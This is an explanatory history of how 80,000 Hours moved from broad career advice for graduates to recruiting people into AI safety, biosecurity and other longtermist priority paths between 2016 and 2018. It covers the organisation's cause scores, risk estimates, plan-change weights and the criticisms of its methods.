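# How 80,000 Hours turned to longtermist career advice, 2016 to 2018

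## What 80,000 Hours advised up to the end of 2016

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on how to enter them. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career. Between 2016 and 2018, its staff shifted their focus from general advice for graduates across many causes to filling a small number of roles. These roles were in AI safety, biosecurity, global priorities research (the study, mainly in philosophy and economics, of which problems most deserve money and effort) and related work.

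80,000 Hours came out of a circle of philosophers and students in Oxford. In December 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate 10% of their lifetime income, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, and for about a year it was called High Impact Careers, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The Centre for Effective Altruism was founded the same year as an umbrella body for the two projects, and its founders came up with the term "effective altruism" while setting it up, according to the centre's *About CEA*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. MacAskill's *Effective Altruism*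 adds the words "impartially considered", meaning that a stranger abroad counts for as much as a neighbour.

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd traces his part in the project to figures that Ord showed him on the cost-effectiveness of health treatments in poor countries. The best treatments did about 10 times as much good per dollar as the average one and 60 times as much as the median. The original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments still ranked highest after correction. From global health the founders moved on to factory farming, and then, after meeting researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to future generations. In 2014 and 2016 the staff still wrote of "the long-run future", but this interest later became known as longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are the most important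 consideration, or among the most important, in deciding what to do. Longtermism directs attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

### Earning to give

The public knew 80,000 Hours mainly for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large share of the income. MacAskill, writing for 80,000 Hours (2015), called this a misconception but accepted much of the blame. The team had led with earning to give at the launch as a marketing strategy, and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to write about it. The reputation was also partly accurate, since the early team believed that a large proportion of people should earn to give for the long term.

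The advice had widened well before that post. 80,000 Hours (2013) listed tech entrepreneurship, consulting, party politics, founding effective non-profits and working in international organisations as paths that looked promising in July 2013. For the 2015 post, MacAskill asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers, including his own, ranged from 10% to 20%.

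His main reason was that effective altruist organisations now reported more trouble finding people than finding money. Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, planned to spend most of its resources over the next 30 to 40 years. Research on the safe development of AI, an extremely niche field a couple of years earlier, had attracted millions from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If organisations have plenty of money but too few capable people, a graduate contributes more by working for them than by donating.

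MacAskill acknowledged that the shortage of people might be temporary. He also thought that someone who put global poverty first, and rated direct cash transfers highly, should probably want more than 10% of graduates to earn to give. Hurford replied in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people* that the right share for the movement was closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%, partly because each employee of an effective altruist organisation creates so much room for donations. The case against earning to give therefore already depended partly on the cause, and was strongest in small fields where large donors had recently arrived.

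### Which causes the staff ranked highest

The staff published their own ranking in January 2014. In 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) they scored eleven causes for importance, for tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and for uncrowdedness (how little others were already doing). These were the first six:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
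|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

80,000 Hours described the scores as informed guesses and warned readers not to make too much of the order. It also admitted a conflict of interest, since the top two causes were the ones it and its parent charity worked on. "Prioritisation research" is an older name for global priorities research. Within that field, the staff already preferred work on what does the most good in the long run.

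AI had a modest place in this list, under global catastrophic risks and next to synthetic biology. It was included as part of "an unusual view we take seriously" that the gravest dangers may come from new technologies. The whole category ranked no higher than third because its tractability was low: nobody could say with confidence which interventions would reduce such risks.

However, the authors already fully accepted the moral premise of longtermism. They wrote that future people deserve moral consideration, and they marked global health down because they knew little about its effects on the long-run future. They added that for a reader who gave future generations less weight, factory farming would rise to second place and global health to third, while global catastrophic risks would drop out of the top five.

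A year later, 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* (2015) presented extreme poverty, factory farming, global catastrophic risks and the search for the best causes side by side, as the causes with the most support in the organisation's community. It gave AI special mention and reported that more and more people were coming to see it as the most important field, while only a handful of researchers and a couple of million dollars were devoted to its risks. But poverty came first on the page, and a reader who went no further would not have learned that the staff had ranked global health sixth.

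Between 2014 and 2016 the staff came to see AI as more important. Todd gives 2016 as the date of the judgement that AI was the most likely source of a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That year an artificial neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. The staff also published a new scoring of problems in 2016, which put AI risk first of ten areas and more than a thousand times ahead of health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The concern for future generations therefore predates the turn of 2016 to 2018 by at least two years, and AI already ranked high when the turn began. Much of the later change was in which causes the staff emphasised to readers and which readers they tried to help.

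### The programme of 2016

In 2016 the staff were still trying to reach a large audience. They had spent the summer of 2015 at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator in California, where they decided to put online content ahead of one-on-one coaching because it could reach far more people (80,000 Hours, 2016). Their main product was a new career guide. The first version, finished in May 2016, had eight articles and over 20,000 words.

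The guide was for graduates in general. In the book version, 80,000 Hours (2017) explained what it means to make a difference and how to do so in any career, and then how to choose a problem by its neglectedness, scale, solvability and the reader's personal fit. About 15,000 people a month read the first article and about 1,500 finished the whole guide, according to the December annual review (80,000 Hours, 2016).

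Alongside the guide, the team ran a four-hour workshop with similar content, some exercises and a pitch for the problems they thought most pressing. They gave it 48 times in 2016, to over 2,000 people, most of them at leading universities such as Oxford and Harvard. An advanced version, on subjects such as how best to help the long-run future, ran only four times. The researchers also wrote nine problem profiles, articles that each assess one global problem and explain how to work on it. One covered global priorities research and drew on a 2014 investigation. It was released in April with 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on cause prioritisation research* (2016).

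80,000 Hours aimed its advice at talented graduates in their twenties. The staff knew this group best, could reach them cheaply through top universities, and could advise them while they were choosing a career. They also thought talented students were in the best position to solve global problems, so a small audience could have a large effect. In the 80,000 Hours review, they said they aimed to be the "default source of career advice" for any graduate hoping to do good, and so to contribute to ending "global poverty, factory farming, existential risks, and other global challenges".

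80,000 Hours had estimated the cost of reaching students at the world's top 20 universities. These universities had about 200,000 undergraduates, of whom about 50,000 made career choices each year. The most interested 30% came to 15,000 people. Advertising to sign them all up would cost some £60,000 a year, and a team of ten could take most of them through a workshop for about £800,000. 80,000 Hours wrote that it could eventually offer career advice to everyone.

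### What people did with the advice

The staff judged this work by counting plan changes. In the early years, they counted a change as significant if a person's confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20%, the person credited 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible account of how 80,000 Hours had caused the shift. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 such cases by December 2013. Shifts in confidence proved hard to measure, so the staff replaced the definition. The new one, given in 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016), required someone to tell the staff that 80,000 Hours had caused a change in their intended career path, and that the person thought the change would increase their lifetime impact. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* specifies that a new opinion about which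 cause is most pressing did not count if the person's work and donations stayed the same.

The measure therefore relies on people's own accounts of their intentions and what had caused them. From October 2015 the staff also gave each plan change a weight of 0.1, 1 or 10 for its estimated impact. They recorded about 1,400 changes in the first eleven months of 2016, most of them weighted 0.1 or 1. In a random sample of 30 changes weighted 0.1, the largest group was ten people taking corporate jobs to build skills. In a similar sample of changes weighted 1, the largest group was seven people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge.

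Only 32 changes from 2015 and 2016 received the top weight:

| New path | Number |
|---|---|
| Effective altruist organisation | 16 |
| Earning to give (over $100,000 a year in expected donations) | 5 |
| Very wealthy donor to top causes | 3 |
| Running an effective altruism student group | 3 |
| AI safety research | 2 |
| Building up the AI safety field | 1 |
| Graduate study in machine learning | 1 |
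| For-profit start-up for the global poor | 1 |

Half of these people went to work for the movement's own organisations, and four took paths connected with AI safety or machine learning. The staff assigned the weights, so the table reflects their view of what was valuable as well as what their readers did. One of the 16 was Michael Page, a lawyer on track for partnership who gave away most of his income. After reading an 80,000 Hours post on the shortage of talent, he gave up earning to give and went to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He estimated a 75% chance that he would otherwise still be in law.

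The wider readership's priorities already differed widely from the staff's. When 80,000 Hours asked people who had changed their plans which problems they meant to work on, 415 answered, and they could name several. Economic empowerment in poor countries came first with 37%, then health in poor countries with 36%. Climate change drew 32%, AI risk 26% and biosecurity 9%. In the same document, the staff listed their "top priority areas" as promoting effective altruism, global priorities research, AI risk and biosecurity. Among respondents who had switched to a different problem, 15% chose only from those four areas.

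### The AI safety group and the choice for 2017

The staff had already taken a different approach in their December 2015 career review of AI safety research, which they described as work to lower the risk that superintelligent machines do harm their creators did not intend. In their summary, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), they explained how to enter the field but declined to assess whether the cause was important, deferring to others such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence*. From interviews with academics and managers in the field, they concluded that some organisations found it harder to identify researchers than to raise funds. They thought technical work suited people who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics, though they saw room for economists, philosophers and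 historians too. They also warned of some professional risk, because the wider academic community did not yet respect the field.

Readers who wanted to enter the field could fill in a form, which the team used to find a group of potential entrants. The 80,000 Hours review gives the group's size as 46 in one place and 50 in another. The stricter count covers people who had studied a relevant technical subject, worried about existential risk, wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. The team gave the group one-on-one advice, a mailing group and a mentor, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who had been at the Future of Humanity Institute. In August 2016 they added a reading syllabus, which appears in the archive of 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. By the end of the year, one member had taken a job at a leading AI company and another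 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Personal contact mattered in other cases too. Ben Garfinkel, a Yale student interested in quantum cryptography, met Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours over dinner. Wiblin told him to take AI risk seriously and to read *Superintelligence*, and introduced him to a researcher at the Global Priorities Project, a think tank. Garfinkel, who had been sceptical about AI risk, took an internship there and then a post at Yale on the politics of AI.

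The AI group grew faster than the staff had expected, and they wanted to try the same for AI policy and for jobs in effective altruist organisations. They were also worried that medium-value plan changes had grown by 360% over the year, while high-value ones had grown by only about 50%. They thought this was partly because large career changes take several years.

In the December 2016 review, 80,000 Hours chose "upgrading" over introductory content, meaning that it would try to raise the proportion of high-value plan changes. About 10,000 people had read most of the career guide, and the staff guessed that involving these readers more deeply would be easier than winning new ones. A few very large plan changes accounted for much of their estimated impact, and they had so far made little effort to produce more of them. They described their strategy as broadly unchanged and kept the same target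 audience. They set aside the first third of 2017 for upgrading, to be followed by introductory content and then outreach.

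## The case for the long-term future and the new ranking of problems, 2017 to 2018

To move readers into a few unusual fields, 80,000 Hours had to persuade them that those fields mattered most. Its *How important are future generations?* (2013) had already made the core of the case, arguing that a potentially huge future makes the stakes very high. It had also listed the objection that nobody can do good to people who do not yet exist. In the autumn of 2017 the staff made the case at much greater length. Todd wrote an article on what he called the "long-term value thesis", and an article on extinction risk followed in October. Together, the articles drew on a two-hour podcast with Toby Ord from September. Wiblin (2017) introduced the episode, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, by telling listeners that much of the organisation's advice would make little sense without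 these ideas.

### The argument step by step

Madan's *The value of the distant future* reproduces the early wording of Todd's article. Todd's argument starts from the claim that a person's welfare counts the same no matter when they live. He applied this only to helping people in general, and allowed for special duties to family and friends.

Economists often object at this point because they discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, a benefit in 100 years is worth 36% as much as the same benefit today. Todd accepted discounting for money, because people can invest it and earn a return, and because future people may be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar. But he thought neither reason obviously applied to welfare itself. At 3% a year, one person's suffering today would count as much as the suffering of 16 trillion people in 1,000 years. Ord thought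 it made sense to discount future welfare only by the chance that humanity will no longer be around to enjoy it.

The Earth could remain habitable for another 600 to 800 million years, which Todd converted into about 7 million future generations. (A later revision, which Empirics Asia reproduces, gives 21 million, implying generations of about 33 years instead of 100.) Nobody knows whether civilisation will last that long, so Todd multiplied the size of the outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of surviving for 10 million generations gives an expected one million future generations. The total value would be larger if people settled other planets or lived better lives.

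Todd did not want the thesis to depend on counting happy lives. A reader who cares more about knowledge, art or justice could also expect most of it to lie in the future. In the podcast, Ord added an argument based on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership across generations, in which each generation improves what it inherits and passes it on. A generation that destroyed humanity would break that partnership, whatever the value of future happiness.

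This matters for careers only if present actions can affect the distant future. Todd listed several ways they might: speeding up economic and technological progress, preventing extinction, preventing some other permanent change for the worse (such as a totalitarian government that nobody could overthrow), and doing research to find better options. He set aside speeding up progress because the philosopher Nick Beckstead had argued that where civilisation ends up matters more than how soon it gets there, and because the world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on research and development.

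That left extinction as the most pressing concern, because it would permanently remove any chance of a good future. Ord explained that extinction gives people today so much leverage because nobody would be left afterward to invent a remedy, whereas people a million years from now would normally be better placed to help themselves than we are to help them.

Todd qualified the conclusion, calling the long-term future the organisation's "key, but not only, moral concern". He also thought there was a good chance that the organisation had missed some crucial consideration. Ord was by then using the word "longtermism", though for the simpler view that people matter equally whenever they exist. He preferred it to "far future", which suggests an interest in distant generations at the expense of those in between. Some philosophers later went further than Todd. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021)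 defends *strong* longtermism, the claim that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future.

### Estimates of risk and spending

In the October article *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours' staff estimated the chances of particular dangers and found the natural ones small. A kilometre-wide asteroid has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a given century, and Ord estimated that all natural risks together were very unlikely to exceed 1 in 300. The staff thought the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war in the next century was probably above 0.3%.

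For AI, the staff combined two answers from a 2017 survey of 350 researchers. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would outperform humans at all work tasks by the end of the century, and a 5% chance that the result would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 4%. The staff settled on a risk of over 3% for extinction from all causes in the next century.

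AI therefore accounts for most of the total, and the survey answers behind it were unstable. When the surveyors asked about specific occupations before asking about all occupations, the date at which respondents saw a 50% chance moved from 40 years away to 90. 80,000 Hours disclosed this in a footnote. It also pointed out biases in both directions, since AI researchers make their living from the technology and may be too optimistic, while people who study extinction chose the subject because they think it important. Later copies of the article include much higher estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all sources.

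The staff compared the risks with rough figures for annual spending:

| Cause | Annual spending |
|---|---|
| AI safety research | $10 million |
| Extreme pandemic prevention | $1 billion |
| Nuclear security | $1–10 billion |
| The global poor | over $250 billion |
| Climate change | over $300 billion |
| US social welfare | $900 billion |
| Luxury goods | $1.3 trillion |
| Global research and development | $1.5 trillion |

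They gave an economic explanation for the small sums at the top. A country that pays to reduce a global risk receives only part of the benefit. The United States has about 5% of the world's people, so its citizens would get about 5% of the return on its spending. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born yet, so they can't vote or pay.

The article also contained an argument for readers who care only about the present generation. With a world population of about 10 billion by mid-century, a 3% chance of extinction means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty would cause over the same century. The staff guessed that $100 billion could reduce the risk by one percentage point. That would save 100 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity often cited as one of the best ways to help people now, saved a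 life for about $7,500.

This part of the case was much weaker than the rest. Greg Lewis's more detailed estimate was about $300,000 per life saved, 40 times the malaria charity's figure. 80,000 Hours thought Lewis was too conservative because he assumed a risk of only 1%, and said it would not be surprised if the next billion dollars saved lives for under $100 each. It called its own figure an informed guess. A reader who counts only people alive today could reasonably donate to either cause, depending on whose estimate they accept.

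In January 2022, Todd commented on the forum copy of the piece, *The case for reducing existential risk*. He still approved of its approach, but said he would now put less emphasis on asteroids and nuclear war because he thought those risks were small.

### How the scores worked

The staff compared problems with the method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It divides the value of extra work on a problem into three factors:

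- **Scale:** the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- **Solvability:** the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness:** the percent increase in resources that one extra person or dollar provides.

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The staff scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so they could add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A lead of six points in the total means that an extra person or dollar does a thousand times as much good.

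The October article's figures can be used to compare AI risk with health in poor countries. Each year, AI safety research received about $10 million, while the least developed countries and India spent about $300 billion on health. AI risk is therefore 30,000 times more neglected, a difference of about nine points.

AI risk and the diseases of poverty are nearly equal in scale if only people alive this century count. A 4% chance of losing 10 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, compared with perhaps 300 million from the diseases of poverty, a difference of about a quarter of a point. Health scores higher on solvability because decades of evidence show what works. But even if AI risk were 30 times less solvable, it would lose only three points and would keep the thousandfold lead that the staff's 2016 scores had given it.

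So if only the present generation is counted, neglectedness accounts for the whole gap. But if future generations make the stakes a million times higher, as the October article suggests, scale adds another 12 points and becomes the largest factor. AI would then lead by a factor of more than a billion, far more than the staff had ever claimed. This fits with Todd's remark, in the article at Madan, that they cared more about the present than a naive weighing of the numbers would imply.

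### The five areas of 2018

80,000 Hours redesigned its page on global problems in 2018 and put five areas first: AI, biorisk, global priorities research, building effective altruism, and improving institutional decision-making. All five appear in the October article as ways of reducing extinction risk. Work on AI and biorisk addresses particular dangers, while better institutions would help with any danger, including those nobody has foreseen. Global priorities research was meant to find out what to do, and building effective altruism was meant to recruit people who could do it.

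The staff rewrote the AI profile in 2017, and by the end of the year it had about 3,000 readers a month, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017). They worried that a small group might use a powerful system to gain control of the world, and that a system more intelligent than its makers might act in ways they could neither predict nor reverse. The best-defined work on the problem was technical computer science research on how to keep such systems under control, which only about 20 people did full-time.

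But the staff also wanted people who were not computer scientists. They published a guide to careers in AI policy and encouraged generalists to take operations and management jobs at AI research organisations. In the podcast with Wiblin, Ord said that governments had too few people with a scientific background, and that scientific societies needed members who understood ethics and policy.

In biosecurity, the main fear was an engineered virus as contagious as the 1918 flu but deadlier. The 1918 flu killed over 3% of the world's population. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to control because they require huge factories and rare materials, but a few people with doctorates in biology might one day be able to make a virus. 80,000 Hours recommended better disease surveillance, so that authorities could spot a new pandemic sooner, and the 2017 review added biorisk research and policy to the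 roles it wanted to fill. The staff explained the options in podcasts with Howie Lempel and Beth Cameron. They had planned to update the written profiles on biorisk and nuclear security in 2018, but put both off.

In its more recent *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours explains that it ranked pandemics above climate change because climate change will be extremely damaging but is unlikely to end civilisation, while engineered pandemics could be more destructive and work on them receives much less money.

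Only a handful of people worked full-time on global priorities research. Todd wanted them to look for considerations that might overturn the organisation's case for focusing on the long-term future, and for ways to improve the future besides preventing extinction.

The argument for building effective altruism was that the community could grow by recruiting people. For example, someone who spent a year on one-on-one outreach might find one other person with relevant expertise, which would double their contribution. The argument for working on institutional decision-making was that researchers had already found many ways to improve decisions, but few institutions had adopted them.

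Global health and factory farming were not among the five. 80,000 Hours now presented them as options for readers who rejected part of its argument. Someone who saw no large obligation to future generations and doubted that anyone could reduce the risks might do better to work on global health. Someone else might conclude that factory farming was the more important moral issue. The staff accepted that education and health also make societies more resilient, but they thought the effect was too diffuse and the fields too crowded to compete with direct work on the risks.

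### The moral weight of possible people

Many people reject the first step of the argument. On a person-affecting view, we have moral reason to make people happy, but not to create more happy people. Extinction would then be terrible for those who die in it, but the absence of later generations would wrong nobody. Todd illustrated the view's appeal with the example that most people would rather cure a 60-year-old of cancer, giving them 20 more years, than create a new person who would live 80 good years.

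He first considered a life of constant suffering. Everyone agrees that creating such a life would be bad, but the simplest person-affecting view implies that doing so is neutral, because the sufferer does not exist yet. Defenders can say that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones is neutral. Ord tested this asymmetry with three options: create nobody, create a person with a modest quality of life, or create the same person with a high one. If creating a happy life is neutral, the second and third options are each exactly as good as the first, and therefore as good as each other, but the third is clearly better than the second.

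The contradiction disappears if some options cannot be ranked against each other. Ord knew of theories along these lines but objected that they require changes to standard decision theory and can lead to circular preferences, and that no version had won general support after 50 years of attempts. Todd admitted that his own side also had a problem, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who thinks it good to create lives that are barely worth living may have to prefer an enormous population of such lives to a smaller, flourishing one.

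80,000 Hours sided against person-affecting views but gave them some weight, because so many people hold something like them. In practice, it accepted a somewhat greater obligation to people already alive. Ord also argued that the person-affecting objection, even if correct, defeats only the argument from future people's welfare, not the argument from a partnership between generations.

### Whether anyone can predict the effects

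Other critics accept that future people matter but doubt that anyone today can predictably help them. Ord took this doubt seriously and cited Beckstead's point that ordinary good deeds have long-lasting effects too. If saving one life today means one extra person in every later generation, the total effect could also be very large, and it is not obvious how that compares with a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Ord thought work on specific risks was probably better than general improvements such as education, but he considered the question open.

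The staff answered that extinction is an unusually clear case because it is permanent, whereas most effects of an action fade or become impossible to trace. In *Longtermism*, its later rewrite of Todd's article, 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody can study the end of the world in a controlled trial, and says it is less confident about other ways of changing the long-run future.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of this. In *The scope of longtermism*, he agrees that a philanthropist who is free to support any cause could do far worse than choose a longtermist one, but he denies that long-term effects also settle most other decisions, such as a choice between two public health programmes. His criticism does little to weaken the advice of 2017 and 2018, since 80,000 Hours was addressing people who were free to choose their cause. It does count against Todd's broader claim that the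 main reason to help people today is the effect on later generations.

Ord conceded that the argument from welfare would give no reason to prevent extinction if future lives were on average not worth living. He thought the treatment of animals was the best evidence for pessimism, because it had become worse over time, but he expected it to improve as people grew richer and could easily afford humane alternatives. He also argued that because extinction is irreversible, avoiding it lets humanity change its mind later. That gives doubters a good reason to avoid extinction for now, provided that later generations would act on what they learned.

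### The fragility of the scores

The scoring method drew criticism within effective altruism. *Against neglectedness* objects that the movement prizes neglectedness with very little justification. The objection matters a great deal for AI, because neglectedness alone gave it nine points in the example above. The score also depends on where one draws the boundary of a problem. A poor person no charity has reached is a completely neglected "problem", but helping that person does no more good than helping a neighbour in the same position.

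*Evaluation frameworks* argues more generally that there is little reason to rank causes by adding up their scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. Donors and workers want to know how much good their own contribution will do, and these three factors are only indirect evidence of that.

*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that adding the scores assumes the factors are independent, and that there is no general limit to the error if they are not. Suppose AI risk is equally likely to be large and hard to reduce (scale 10, solvability 1) or small and easy to reduce (scale 1, solvability 10). The product is 10 either way, but someone who averages each factor first gets 5.5 for both and a product of about 30, which is three times too high. Such errors can become larger as the factors become more uncertain, and AI risk is among the most uncertain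 problems.

80,000 Hours accepted many of these limits. It described the framework as just one of its tools, discussed its weaknesses alongside those of cost-effectiveness analysis, and told readers to define a problem carefully before scoring it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes an earlier revision in which the staff narrowed neglectedness to money and effort intended for the problem. They admitted that solvability was still difficult to score. The ranking also covered only the problems they had examined. *Best problems to work on?*, a three-dimensional plot of the scores, mentions peace, human rights and cheap green energy among the problems still missing.

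AI could still be ahead if the staff had greatly overestimated it on any one factor, but a tenfold overestimate on all three would erase its thousandfold lead.

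## Fewer people, larger career changes: strategy and audience, 2017 to 2018

At the start of 2017, the staff wanted more high-value plan changes and had promised to triple their total of impact-adjusted points, the weighted count of all plan changes. These aims turned out to conflict, and by the end of the year the staff had given up the second, along with much of the programme they had built for graduates in general.

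### From workshops to one-on-one advice

The workshops ended in February 2017. Staff had noticed that a short appeal on a specialist article could attract unusually promising people. At the end of the AI problem profile, they offered help to anyone who wanted to work in AI safety, and one or two excellent candidates came forward each month. 80,000 Hours found that an hour of one-on-one advice at that time produced more points than an hour of workshops, and many more plan changes with the top weight of 10. Two staff members began advising full-time.

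Applicants wrote out their plans and questions, then spoke to an adviser over Skype for 30 to 60 minutes. The adviser helped them choose between options, introduced them to specialists and suggested jobs or sources of funding. Over half of the year's changes into technical AI safety came from people in their early to mid-twenties who had studied a quantitative subject and knew of effective altruism but weren't active in it.

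The staff dropped the target of tripling all points in June. A change weighted 10 usually came about two years after a person joined the newsletter, so work done in early 2017 could not produce many by December. Several projects planned for the year also suited small changes better than large ones. The new target was 40 new changes weighted 10, up from 19 in 2016. By the end of November the staff had counted 50, about ten of which they found through an extra effort to track results in two of those months.

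Many of the 50 were rated on work they were expected to do but had not yet done. About 30% had not reached a first milestone, such as an offer from a graduate programme, and another 30% were still building skills. The staff judged that 40% were already having an impact. That share was down from 72% in 2016 because more people were now preparing for research careers.

The figures for September 2017 show how few readers the new process served:

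| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | 162,640 |
| Spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review | 3,042 |
| Applied for advice | 225 |
| Tier 1 applicants | 43 |
| Received advice | 41 |
| Expected changes weighted 10 within 18 months | 8 |

Tier 1 applicants were roughly the top fifth, judged by their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on impact and how much advice could help them. About one visitor in 4,000 received advice, and the staff expected one in 20,000 to make a large career change. Costs that month were $65,000, or about $8,100 for each of the eight changes expected. Eight was a rough guess, since conversion rates up to then implied only about four changes within six months.

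Advisers soon had more applicants than they could see. The backlog passed six weeks in November 2017, and the staff closed applications for most of 2018. That year 3,800 people joined a waiting list and 217 received advice.

### The new weights

Under the weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the totals for the two years were as follows:

| Weight | Changes, 2016 | Points, 2016 | Changes, 2017 | Points, 2017 |
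|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 793 | 79 | 728 | 73 |
| 1 | 653 | 653 | 632 | 632 |
| 10 | 19 | 190 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 1,465 | 922 | 1,410 | 1,205 |

Points grew by 31% although the number of career changes fell slightly. But the scale gave each person at most 10 points, and the staff had come to believe that some people in the top category mattered a hundred times more than others. At the end of 2017 they added weights of 100 and 1,000 and recalculated earlier years. The new totals were about 1,200 for 2016 and about 2,400 for 2017, so output appeared to have doubled.

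Three-quarters of that increase came from one person's plan change. The staff had first recorded it in 2016, and they thought they would have valued it at about $3 million then. In 2017 they raised the estimate to $20 million and the rating from 100 to 1,000, making it the only plan change rated that high. Without the extra 900 points, the total would have risen by about a quarter, a little less than under the old weights. The apparent doubling is therefore weak evidence about whether advising worked better than workshops.

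The new scale changed how the staff saw their audience. They estimated that all their plan changes together were worth the same as $55.8 million in donations. One person accounted for 36% of this and the next nine for 27%, while the 1,500 changes weighted 1 made up only 19%. On the old scale, the same ten people would have contributed 100 of 2,660 points, or about 4%. A programme that reached thousands of students looked productive when the top weight was 10, but on the new estimates it would have taken nearly 2,900 typical changes weighted 1 to match the most valuable person.

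### Reasons for a narrower audience

At the end of 2017 the staff changed their stated aim from helping "as many people as possible" to filling key roles in the most pressing problems. In 2018 they planned to concentrate on career changes rated 100. Changes rated 100 or higher accounted for over half of their estimated past impact, and they thought it would be easier to find one more person whose change rated 100 than a hundred more whose changes rated 1.

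They also thought that an organisation could broaden a narrow audience later more easily than it could narrow a broad one, and that a small group of committed people would be easier to coordinate. Donors preferred a few large changes to many small ones, and the staff expected large effects on a few people to be easier to demonstrate. But a year later they wrote that changes rated 100 were especially hard to evaluate because there were so few of them.

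The staff also used a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism to choose priority paths and to estimate the value of their plan changes. The leaders said the community's main bottleneck was moving interested people into priority roles. The organisations in the survey valued three extra years of a senior employee's time at $3.6 million and three years of a junior employee's at $1.2 million.

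The argument relied heavily on the survey, but the respondents led organisations that wanted to hire the people whose value they were estimating. The staff got similar answers when they repeated the survey in 2018, but trusted the figures less after discussing them in more depth. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours admits it gave too little thought to the senior staff time that hiring and managing a recruit can take. The staff kept their core advice but said that neither they nor others should rely on the numbers.

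As 80,000 Hours aimed for higher-rated career changes, it also sought an older audience. In December 2017 the staff moved their focus from people aged 20 to 25 to people aged 25 to 32, because younger people could rarely make a change rated 100. In an appendix to the next annual review, 80,000 Hours (2019) moved the focus again, to people aged 25 to 35 with experience relevant to a priority path.

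The academic bar for AI safety research also rose. In early 2018, some leading people in the field told the staff that entrants should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. The career review set the threshold at the top ten, whereas the 2015 version had suggested the top 20. By then, some people advised in 2017 were following an outdated recommendation, though the staff thought their studies would still be useful for AI policy, engineering or earning to give.

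### Priority paths

The staff wrote their first explicit list of priority paths in 2017. They combined the leaders' views with their own analysis of what was holding back work on each top problem and which fields they could most easily help people enter. New entries included AI policy and strategy, biorisk research and policy, research on decision-making, and expertise on China.

80,000 Hours gave readers a full public explanation in August 2018 in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*. The article set out five broad categories of career, which the staff thought would give almost any graduate at least one good option, and ten priority paths for people with the right abilities. In a forum post about it, *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, the staff acknowledged that their views had changed a lot and that readers' impressions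 would take time to catch up. They later judged the article to be probably the most important piece they published that year. They also published new articles on operations management and China specialists alongside it.

The podcast took up much of the remaining effort. It began in 2017 with 15 episodes, ten of them about top priority paths. In 2018 the team released 34 more, about 66 hours in total, and subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000. Website visitors stayed flat at 1.6 million, but the total time people spent with the organisation's material grew by 60%. The team spent less than one full-time person's hours on writing articles. The staff accepted this trade-off because they expected listeners to become better applicants, and because people who had made large plan changes often praised the podcast.

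The job board listed about ten jobs at its launch in 2017. After 70,000 views, the staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, so they decided not to invest more in it. A year later it was adding over 50 vacancies a month and sending more than 5,000 clicks a month to employers. People had found jobs through it at the AI company DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. These hires were the first sign that online material might produce a large plan change without personal contact.

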